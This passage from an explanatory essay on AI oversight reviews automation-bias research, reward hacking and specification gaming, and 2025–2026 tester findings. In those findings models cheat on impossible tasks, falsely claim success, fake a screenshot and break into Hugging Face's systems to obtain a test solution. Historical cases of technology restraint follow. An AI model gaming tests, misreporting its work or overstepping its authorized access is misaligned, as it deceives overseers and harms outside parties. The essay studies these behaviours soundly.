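Legislators have still relied on human supervisors. In 2022 Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee these algorithms. Green argued that people mostly can't do what the policies require, and that the policies can do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can adopt software that would be indefensible if used alone, on the grounds that an official makes the final decision. The official then takes the blame for the software's mistakes, while the vendor and the agency benefit from its use.

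COMPAS, the risk score at the centre of ProPublica's dispute with its maker, is one of Green's examples. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider the score at sentencing, partly because they remained free to disagree with it. That safeguard works only if judges can tell when the score is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts an experiment by Green and Yiling Chen in which people made pretrial decisions with and without such a score. In some conditions, the score widened the racial gap in their decisions.

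Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public has a chance to accept or reject the plan. He did not want governments to remove the official and leave the software in charge. His argument is strongest where the promise of oversight gets a bad system approved. It is weaker where a government would have used the system anyway, because a defendant can at least argue with a judge.

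The most important of these laws is the EU's AI Act. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the law calls automation bias. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

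Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

How much the article achieves will depend on details it leaves open. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns each duty into questions for the companies involved, such as when an overseer should disregard the output and how they will be alerted to such cases. If a company can't answer these questions, its supervisor is only nominal, and Green's criticism would apply even if the company had met every formal requirement.

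### How to make supervision work better

Many specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, would reply that these failures come from badly designed jobs. In their view, companies give supervisors too much to watch and too little training, then blame them. There is evidence for this, though some popular remedies do little.

Skitka tested several remedies for automation bias on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no difference, and neither did ordering students to check the aid's instructions or putting the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining automation bias to the students reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 out of 6 to 2.6, but did not help them notice events the aid had missed. This gives some support to the AI Act's demand for awareness of automation bias, but only as a way to stop people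 following wrong instructions. The result for pairs is less relevant to the Act's rule about two people, because Skitka's copilots had arithmetic to do and did not check anything separately.

The design of the task matters more than urging people to be careful. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people followed wrong advice less often if they had to think before seeing it, for example by making their own decision first, but people least liked the designs that worked best. According to the research that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews, explanations of an AI's advice can make people rely on the AI too much, but they help when checking an answer is much easier than working it out. In hiring, BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that showing several ratings of a candidate instead of one overall score reduced overreliance, while reminding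 people that they were responsible for the decision did not.

Workload also has a large effect. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found that people who had to fly a simulated aircraft while monitoring an automated system missed many of its failures, but people who only had to monitor it caught most of them. Dividing a task between people and AI may work better than having a person check everything. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern in their 2026 review, although the experiments differed in other ways that could explain it.

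People can also check AI at fixed points in research. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) compared 280 runs of AI-assisted social science, with and without stages at which a person had to approve the work. It concludes that human oversight makes such research reliable. The experiment did not record how long the people approving the work spent or what they paid attention to, so it offers little guidance on keeping them alert when they have hundreds of papers to approve.

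All of these remedies take time, and companies usually buy the machines to save time. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise. Simulators can provide some of that practice, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. For those faults, training can at best teach general strategies for working out what is wrong.

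### Rare failures in the laboratory

Suppose a system makes one dangerous error in 10,000 decisions. A researcher would need roughly 100 errors, and so about a million decisions, to estimate the share that people catch to within about ten percentage points. No laboratory can arrange that, so experimenters plant errors at much higher rates. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100, and the doctors in Pakistan got bad advice on half their cases.

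Experiments in which machines fail often probably make supervisors look better than they are. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1 in 100 did. Nobody knows how much higher the rate would be for something that turns up once in a career.

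Other features of the laboratory may make supervisors look worse than they are. Students who take part for course credit have less reason to concentrate than a pilot who could die in a crash. Professionals also know their equipment and have colleagues to ask. The pilots who shut down the engine show that experts make mistakes too, but they knew they were in a simulator. Researchers therefore can't apply error rates from these experiments to a power station or a military headquarters. The findings about what makes supervision better or worse are more likely to hold outside the laboratory, especially those that have appeared in several kinds of work.

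The experimenters also knew the right answer, and in many cases the supervisor could have found it. The students in Skitka's experiment, for example, had gauges that were never wrong. People who supervise an AI system more capable than they are may have nothing comparable to check it against.

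## Tests of whether AI systems do what their designers intended

A company can test a system before anyone uses it instead of relying on a supervisor to catch errors. If ordinary software fails a test, an engineer can look for the faulty line. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains that the usual methods of software safety are not enough for AI because they assume that people have explicitly programmed how the system controls itself. In a learning system, the designers write an objective and training produces the behaviour, so there may be no faulty line to find when a test fails.

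In reinforcement learning, a common form of machine learning, a program called an agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that scores the results. Training makes the agent more likely to take actions that lead to high rewards. It produces a policy, which determines what the agent does in each situation.

A policy can be wrong because the reward doesn't measure what the designers want, but it can also be wrong when the reward is correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. In training the coin was always in the same place. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. The training scores could not have revealed the problem, because going to the coin and going to that spot had always earned the same reward.

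### The boat race

The best-known case of a wrong reward comes from CoastRunners, a computer game about boat racing. Players get points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Researchers at OpenAI used the game to measure learning systems, assuming that the score would still reflect how well an agent raced. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, December 2016) describes what happened. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. The scores are not a fair comparison of skill, since the people were presumably trying to win the race.

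A simplified example shows why the agent settled on circling, using invented numbers that give the same 20% difference. Suppose each target is worth 100 points, a run lasts two minutes, and a circle in the lagoon takes six seconds. A boat that completes the course hits 50 targets and then stops scoring.

| What the boat does | Targets hit | Points for targets | Points for finishing | Total reward |
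|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the course | 50 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Circles in the lagoon | 20 × 3 = 60 | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |

Under this reward, circling is the better policy, and a training procedure that finds it has worked correctly. The designers could add a bonus for finishing, but it would have to exceed 1,000 points. In a four-minute run, the circling boat would collect 12,000 points, and the bonus would have to exceed 7,000. To set the bonus correctly, the designers need to know how much the best wrong policy can score, and they may not know that such a policy exists.

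Clark and Amodei suggested training an agent to imitate human players, asking people to rate its behaviour, or letting it learn the purpose of a race from many similar games. They recognised that these methods could also go wrong. For example, an agent that had played many games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might learn that leaving the road never matters much.

### Concrete problems and a list of loopholes

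Six months earlier, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had tried to turn such worries into ordinary research. They defined an accident as a case where a designer had a certain task in mind and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They avoided superintelligence on purpose, because they thought extreme scenarios led to needlessly speculative discussion. Researchers who disagreed about the distant future could therefore run the same experiments. Their five problems all apply to an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

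| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision, if its reward is for seeing no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away somebody's phone, because it can't ask people about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

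Simple remedies often fail. If designers penalise the robot for every change in its surroundings, it has a reason to stop people from changing anything. They could instead limit its influence, using a standard measure that counts the different outcomes an agent can bring about. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes would count as a single bit, because it offers only two outcomes. Ashby's law has the same weakness, since it also counts outcomes without weighing their importance.

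*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases and found gaps in the scheme. The crash in Tempe suggests one such gap. Uber's software struggled with a situation its engineers had not prepared for, which fits the scheme well enough, but none of the five problems covers a company's decision to switch off the car's other braking systems.

Reward hacking is now also known as specification gaming, which *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Victoria Krakovna published a list of cases in *Specification gaming examples in AI* in April 2018, and by 2020 the list had about 60. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red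 block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. In another, people judged from a video whether a simulated hand had grasped a ball, and the hand learned to look as if it had by hovering between the ball and the camera.

The list shows that specification gaming happens in many kinds of systems, but not how often, because people submit the funny and surprising cases and nobody counts the agents that learned what their designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues also argue that the problem gets harder as algorithms improve, because a stronger algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, and in that case the weaker one would come closer to what the designers intended.

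### Surprise and loss of control

An unexpected solution can be a good one. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37, which at first baffled experts. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to the program 5–0, explains on Google Arts & Culture that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would choose the move. It helped AlphaGo win the game. DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes Lee as saying that he had thought the program merely calculated probabilities, but changed his mind when he saw the move. Lee won the fourth game with a move that was just as improbable.

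Nobody at DeepMind had foreseen move 37, but it was what they had asked for. Krakovna and colleagues put it on the same spectrum as the upside-down Lego block, with no objective way to tell the two apart. That is right for the algorithm, since both are unusual ways to get a high reward. But the designers can tell them apart by asking whether they still want the result once they have seen it. This is easy in Go, because the designers would accept any legal win. It is harder when they can't judge the result, or see it only after it has done damage.

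In the summer of 2017, the press mistook another surprising AI result for a narrow escape. IBTimes UK ran the headline "Facebook shuts down AI experiment after chatbots start speaking in their own language" and added that people had called the development "scary". *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment, in which bots were trained to bargain over a few books, hats and balls. Each bot had private values for the items, worth 10 points in all, and neither scored anything if they failed to agree. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised to improve their scores.

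Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, said there had been "no reward to sticking to English language", according to Snopes. The bots began repeating words as shorthand, which Batra compared to saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of something. Mike Lewis told Snopes that there was "no panic" and that the project had not been shut down. The Independent also reported that nobody had panicked. The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so they stopped those runs and changed the training. Their paper had described the method in June, weeks before the alarmed headlines. They let only one of the two bots learn from the bargaining, and after every four updates to improve its score, they added one to make it imitate people.

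This was mild specification gaming and an example of control that worked, since the researchers noticed, understood and corrected the problem, and nothing opposed them. A less publicised but more interesting result was that some bots learned to show interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could later "concede" it. Nobody had designed this, and unlike the garbled English, it could easily escape notice. When the most score-driven bots reached a deal with a person, they averaged 8.0 points, against 6.2 for bots that only imitated people. But they reached a deal in only 57% of negotiations, against 77%, so their average across all negotiations was no better, at 4.6 points against 4.7.

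### What testers found in 2025 and 2026

Today's language models also go through reinforcement learning, with rewards for things such as pleasing users and passing automatic tests of their code. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a harmless result. OpenAI wanted to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, and its scoring model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. Several versions of ChatGPT then brought up goblins far too often.

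Rogero wrote this survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for decades, but much of its evidence comes from AI companies and outside testers. One tester, the non-profit METR, measures what AI agents can do. In 2025 it gave a model a task with an exploitable loophole and varied the instructions. The model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original instructions, 80% when told "Please do not cheat", and 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer had likely intended. The differences may be due to chance, but neither added instruction stopped the cheating.

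Developers report such results themselves in system cards, which describe a new model and its tests. The figures below come from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, as summarised in *Reward Hacking*. The tasks had no legitimate solution, so a model could only give up or cheat.

| Share of attempts with cheating | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
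| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model did better on every row and responded more to the instruction. It is unclear whether this is a general trend. Rogero cites two comparisons in which more capable models mostly gamed their tests more often, though in each, one company's models were an exception. Rogero also cites a third comparison, in which more capable models gamed their tests less often.

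METR also examined how companies use agents internally in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. On the hardest tasks, 16% of apparently successful runs involved cheating, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and engaged in some form of concealment. In one case, an agent faked a screenshot of a web application as evidence that it had finished.

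In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable, so it had to use other evidence to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

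The following month, OpenAI models taking an internal security test with deliberately reduced safeguards broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get the test's solution, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI could still identify the model responsible and control access to it, and that a model nobody could locate or shut off would be a different and harder problem. The breach harmed an outside company, which made it much more serious than a boat going in circles, but people could still stop it.

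OpenAI then based a test on the incident to see whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the public product's safeguards, did so 48% of the time. OpenAI reported 0% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

### The International AI Safety Report 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the broadest official assessment, came out in February 2026, before most of these results. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Bengio and colleagues conclude that current systems are not capable enough to cause a loss of control that people could reverse only at extreme cost or not at all, though they show early signs of the abilities needed. Experts still disagree widely about how likely such a loss of control is.

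According to the *International AI Safety Report*, an AI system would need both the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use that ability, and people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it the opportunity. Most evidence about the ability and the tendency comes from laboratories, where researchers have found that models can act against the oversight meant to check them. The 2025 edition reported only "modest" progress towards such abilities. The edition a year later reported that models had become better at planning and at exploiting loopholes in tests, and now regularly recognised when they were being tested.

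One of their reasons for reassurance is now out of date. They wrote that agents could not work on their own for long, though they reliably completed some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. Four months later, METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was tasks that would take a person about 11 hours, but that figure is uncertain and the model completes tasks of that length only half the time. Judgements about "current systems" therefore need a date. The change doesn't overturn the conclusion, since a system needs several abilities at once to escape control, and the length of the tasks it can complete doesn't measure its tendencies.

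### Contrived settings, leading prompts and human words

Critics object that many of these tests are contrived. A model can't succeed honestly at an impossible task, so a 45% rate of cheating on such tasks doesn't mean that it cheats on 45% of its work. METR partly agrees, explaining in a later progress report that it gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour and relied more on incidents and on cheating in its own evaluations. There is also some evidence from ordinary use. Rogero cites an analysis of real coding sessions by the research group Transluce, which found many false claims of success and attempts to weaken checks. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained severe cases. That rate is far lower than on the impossible tasks, but people run an enormous number of coding sessions.

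A related complaint is that testers prompt the behaviour they find. METR accepts that a task's wording can change how often a model cheats, and a model told to get the highest score might reasonably treat a loophole as allowed. This explanation fits the boat, which had no instructions apart from its score. It fits less well for models that cheat after being told not to, although Mythos Preview's improvement suggests that clear instructions have begun to help.

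The words "cheating", "deceiving" and "obsession" suggest a mind with intentions, which is the mistake Johnson and Verdicchio thought Omohundro had made about "drives". Researchers can mostly define such terms without assuming a mind. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs or using strategies that the task disallows, and Bengio and colleagues define deception and similar abilities purely by a system's outputs and their effects. METR is less careful in its list of incidents, where it describes agents as acting "deliberately" and "knowingly". It has some grounds for this, because models often write out their reasoning before they act, and some have written things like "Let's hack." That reasoning is better evidence than an apology written afterwards, but it may not be what produced the action.

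*LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, by flyingpenguin, accuses METR of presenting an old failure as new, and correctly notes that Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that pursue a slightly wrong purpose. But an old problem can become more serious, and the same piece accepts that models have become good enough at gaming the measurement to defeat it.

### What a test can establish

One failure proves that a system can fail in a certain way, but passing every trial only limits how often it is likely to fail. Suppose a company runs 300 independent trials and sees no failures. A model that fails 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing them all, so the company can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. If customers then give the model a million similar tasks a day, it could still fail at almost 10,000 of them.

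Even that calculation assumes that customers' tasks resemble the trials and that the model behaves the same way in both. The coin in the video game shows how the first assumption can fail, and the second is doubtful because some models recognise tests. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The 0% result is encouraging, but it covers one kind of overreach, and OpenAI built the test after a failure of that kind.

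METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggests that the company would also have noticed something worse. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. This makes the evidence hard to interpret, and METR says that outsiders can't settle the matter with tests before release. They would need deep access to a company's internal systems. METR wasn't fully independent either, since OpenAI had to approve its post before publication, though METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions.

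A test also has to measure what the designers intended. The boat would have passed any test based on its score. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats defining a system's purpose as a separate task from verifying that the system works as specified.

Testing a model also doesn't cover everything about the system people end up using. Bengio and colleagues stress the importance of the surrounding processes, the model's access and its permissions, all of which can change after testing. A model that is harmless in a customer service chat can be dangerous if it has the passwords to a power company's computers. Companies therefore still depend on people noticing problems during use. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI advised users to supervise the agent's work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers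 couldn’t measure it* objected that inexperienced users probably won't notice when an agent oversteps until the damage is done, and that the reason to buy an agent is to avoid having to supervise it.

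## Whether societies have steered or stopped technologies: the historical record

A company that tests and supervises its AI agents controls, at best, its own agents. It cannot decide whether its rivals build more powerful ones or how a country changes once most offices use AI agents. Tegmark was worried about this wider kind of control when he spoke to Achenbach.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner thought that societies mostly lack control over their technology. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he argued that many people make small, sensible decisions about their own tools, and that these add up to results nobody chose. He called this "technological drift". He did not claim that machines have a will or that technology follows a fixed course.

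One of his examples comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s they replaced sleds and skis with snowmobiles, which let them do the annual roundup in a single operation. They no longer stayed close to the animals all winter, so the reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the mechanised roundups strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles also cost money to buy and run, and many families had to sell their animals and give up herding. A community of near equals quickly divided into winners and losers, an outcome none of the herders had chosen when they adopted snowmobiles.

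Winner thought this was a problem for democracy. People are supposed to organise to defend their interests, but they can't organise against an effect they don't expect, and the losers find out who they are only after the change has happened. People also adjust their goals to fit the technical means they have, which Winner called "reverse adaptation" in a passage that Mars Hill Audio discusses. A society that adjusted its goals this way could still pass Chin and colleagues' test for being in control.

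### Collingridge's dilemma, and two replies

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to control a technology. Developers can change a technology easily while it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology and resist any change. Car manufacturers, for example, had put millions of polluting cars on the road before governments made them reduce exhaust emissions.

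*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares Collingridge's dilemma with several decades of experience and rejects its strongest form. Many new technologies do harm in familiar ways, so regulators know early on what to measure. A new engine, for example, emits gases that chemists already understand. In civil aviation and nuclear power, serious accidents are hard to predict, but there are few operators and almost everyone accepts strict precautions. Control has been much harder where the harm arose in a way nobody knew of, where it depended on how people would use the technology, or where one name covered a loose group of different technologies. The article puts AI in the last group. A law against "AI" could easily cover harmless software and miss a dangerous system. Collingridge did not think the problem hopeless either. According to *Collingridge's dilemma and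 technoscience* (2010), he proposed ways to keep a technology controllable, mostly by preferring designs that people can cheaply reverse.

Many historians and sociologists object to the picture of technology as a force that sweeps people along. The historian Alex Roland compares an invention to an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) applies this idea to AI, and Johnson and Verdicchio's attention to the people behind an AI system belongs to the same tradition. One of Jedlička's examples is the width of railway track in Britain. Parliament made a real political choice when it settled the width by law in 1846, but by then companies had laid about 1,900 miles of the narrower track and fewer than 300 of the wider. Parliament chose the narrower track even though the wider had done better in official trials. Earlier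 decisions had made the narrower track much the cheaper option.

Winner could accept most of this, since the herders in his example also adopted their technology without being forced to. But they had no way to find out what the consequences would be and decide together whether to accept them. Some groups do, such as Old Order Amish communities in the United States, which discuss a new device before they let members use it. Many of these communities allow a shared telephone outside the house but not one inside. Few larger societies have a similar process.

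The American scholar James Beniger described a nineteenth-century loss of control that people later repaired. As Edge's *A Crisis of Control* summarises his account, industry's ability to process materials outgrew people's ability to process information. Trains, for example, travelled faster than news of where they were. After two passenger trains collided on the Western Railroad in Massachusetts in 1841, the company introduced strict timetables and clear lines of responsibility. The telegraph and the punch-card machine that Herman Hollerith built for the US census also helped restore control.

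Edge's essay calls the present situation the mirror image of that crisis, because information technology itself is now hard to supervise. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital switched on a faulty program, which made more than four million deals in the 45 minutes the firm's programmers took to find and fix the fault. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm.

Beniger's history gives good reason to think that supervision can catch up. But catching up took about half a century, and it was done by building new machines to keep track of the old ones. Companies already do the same with AI. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, for example, automated reviewers took over much of the checking. This works only if the monitoring system does not share the faults of the system it monitors. Beniger's managers were also trying to run the railways safely rather than decide whether railways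 should exist.

### The recombinant DNA pause

Scientists once stopped their own work to consider whether it was safe. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague elsewhere warned that the bacteria might spread cancer genes, and Berg's group postponed the experiment. The worry grew as techniques for combining DNA from different species (recombinant DNA) improved. On 26 July 1974 Berg and others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join genes from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

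The pause lasted seven months and was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, where the Future of Life Institute held its AI meeting in 2017. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* allowed most of the work to resume, with stricter safeguards for experiments judged riskier. A few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, remained off limits. In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research in America, issued detailed rules. One safety level required bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

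Thirty years later Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, wrote that scientists had done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented hazard to public health. The case shows that researchers can stop, but is poor evidence that stopping averts disasters, because there was probably no disaster to avert. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that nobody could have known this at the time, so one could also see the decision to resume as a gamble that turned out well.

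The pause was easy to keep partly because nobody was selling anything yet. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that this soon changed. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors, co-founded Genentech in April 1976. Early in 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, who was trying to clone the rat insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the cloned genes before eventually destroying them. Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would succeed on later questions, where money and irreconcilable values were already involved.

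### The Montreal Protocol

Refrigerators and spray cans used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1974, two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. A large industry already depended on CFCs by then, so on Collingridge's account it should have been too late to control them. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses continued. In 1985, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to cut production on a fixed timetable.

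The United Nations Environment Programme reports that production of the substances controlled under the Montreal Protocol fell from more than 1.8 million tonnes in 1987 to about 45,000 tonnes by the end of 2010. Every country has ratified the treaty, and its controls have lasted more than 35 years. An expert panel found that the ozone layer was on track to recover, according to Global Issues' *Ozone layer recovery is on track, due to success of Montreal Protocol* (2023).

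A small number of chemical companies made most of the gases, and they could sell substitutes instead. Richer countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Cheating was also hard to hide for long, because anybody with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. However, the treaty only asked people to give up a group of chemicals, and they could keep using refrigerators.

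### Heritable genome editing

Editing an embryo's genes changes every cell of the future child, who can pass the changes on. After a tool called CRISPR made gene editing cheap, scientists called in 2015 for a halt to any such editing in human reproduction. *Trust in Science* describes how they followed much the same steps as in the 1970s, moving from informal talks to a published appeal and then a large conference. Many countries already had laws against this kind of editing.

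In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Chinese officials tightened their rules, and most scientists condemned the experiment.

The restraint has therefore lasted for more than a decade with one known breach. That is a good record in most respects, but it did not protect the three children born from the edited embryos. The public learned of the experiment only after the first two, who were twins, were born. It is also unclear how much of the restraint is due to the prohibition, because CRISPR can make unintended changes and most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos screened instead. The prohibition may be harder to maintain as the technique improves.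 In 2025 American start-ups funded by technology investors announced that they were researching embryo editing.

### Four conditions, and how they apply to AI

The cases differ in how much societies gave up by holding back, how many people had to cooperate, how easily others could detect a breach, and how much money people could make.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | CFCs | Heritable genome editing | Advanced AI |
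|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of restraint | Some months' delay | Moderate, once there were substitutes | Low for most families | Very high, especially for anyone who stops alone |
| Number of actors | A small research community | Few large producers, but many countries | Any skilled team with access to embryos | Few leading companies, but many users of published models |
| Ease of detection | Fairly easy among colleagues | Easy, from air samples | Hard before a birth | Easy for large data centres, hard for what runs in them |
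| Commercial pull | Weak at first, strong by 1976 | Strong, but substitutes also sold | Weak so far, but growing | Very strong |

Cost and commercial incentives are the biggest obstacles to restraining AI. Companies that stopped making CFCs could sell the same customers another gas, but a company that stops developing more capable AI may lose its customers to a rival. Governments similarly fear falling behind other countries. A ban on particular dangerous abilities would resemble the Montreal Protocol more than a general halt would, because companies could keep selling AI without those abilities.

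The number of actors is more favourable to control, since only a handful of companies can train the most advanced systems. But some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies. Inspectors could find a huge data centre by its power supply and chip purchases, much as scientists detect CFCs in the air, but they could not tell from outside whether it was training a dangerous model or serving an ordinary one.

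Three cases can't establish which of the four conditions matters most, or whether they are the right four. Conditions that fit are easy to find once the outcomes are known. Leaded petrol doesn't fit the four well. Few companies made the additive, anyone could measure the lead, and there were alternatives, yet drivers used leaded petrol from the 1920s until 2021, when Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. The choice of cases also affects how common restraint appears. A list that began with machine guns and nuclear weapons would show much less of it, while technologies that people quietly abandoned leave few records and are rarely listed. The comparison is more useful for finding obstacles to an AI agreement than for estimating the chances of one.

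### From the pause letter to the withdrawal of two models

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called for governments to step in if the laboratories did not do so quickly. The letter cited human cloning and heritable genome editing as proof that societies can pause a technology. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

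No leading company announced a pause, and four months later Musk launched an AI company of his own. Unlike the NIH in the 1970s, the people who wanted the pause were not funding the research. The letter added to the pressure on governments. That October President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs, though not to stop them, and in November Britain held an international summit on AI safety. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In October 2025 the institute tried again with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, but this did not stop anyone either.

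The US government intervened in 2026, though not in the way the signatories had asked. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

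The withdrawal is the clearest evidence so far that a government can take a leading AI system off the market. It worked because the models ran on computers Anthropic controlled or rented, and it would not have worked on a model people had already downloaded. It lasted only 19 days and did not stop anyone from training the next model. Outsiders can't easily judge whether officials used the power well. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

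Congress could give such powers a firmer legal basis. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require approval before any advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. None of the three had become law by 4 December 2026.

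### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if no machine rebels or seizes anything and there is no dangerous model for a regulator to block. In this account, companies, governments and individuals hand over one task after another because AI does it better or more cheaply, and those who refuse fall behind. The process resembles the drift Winner described, but it leads to a much worse outcome.

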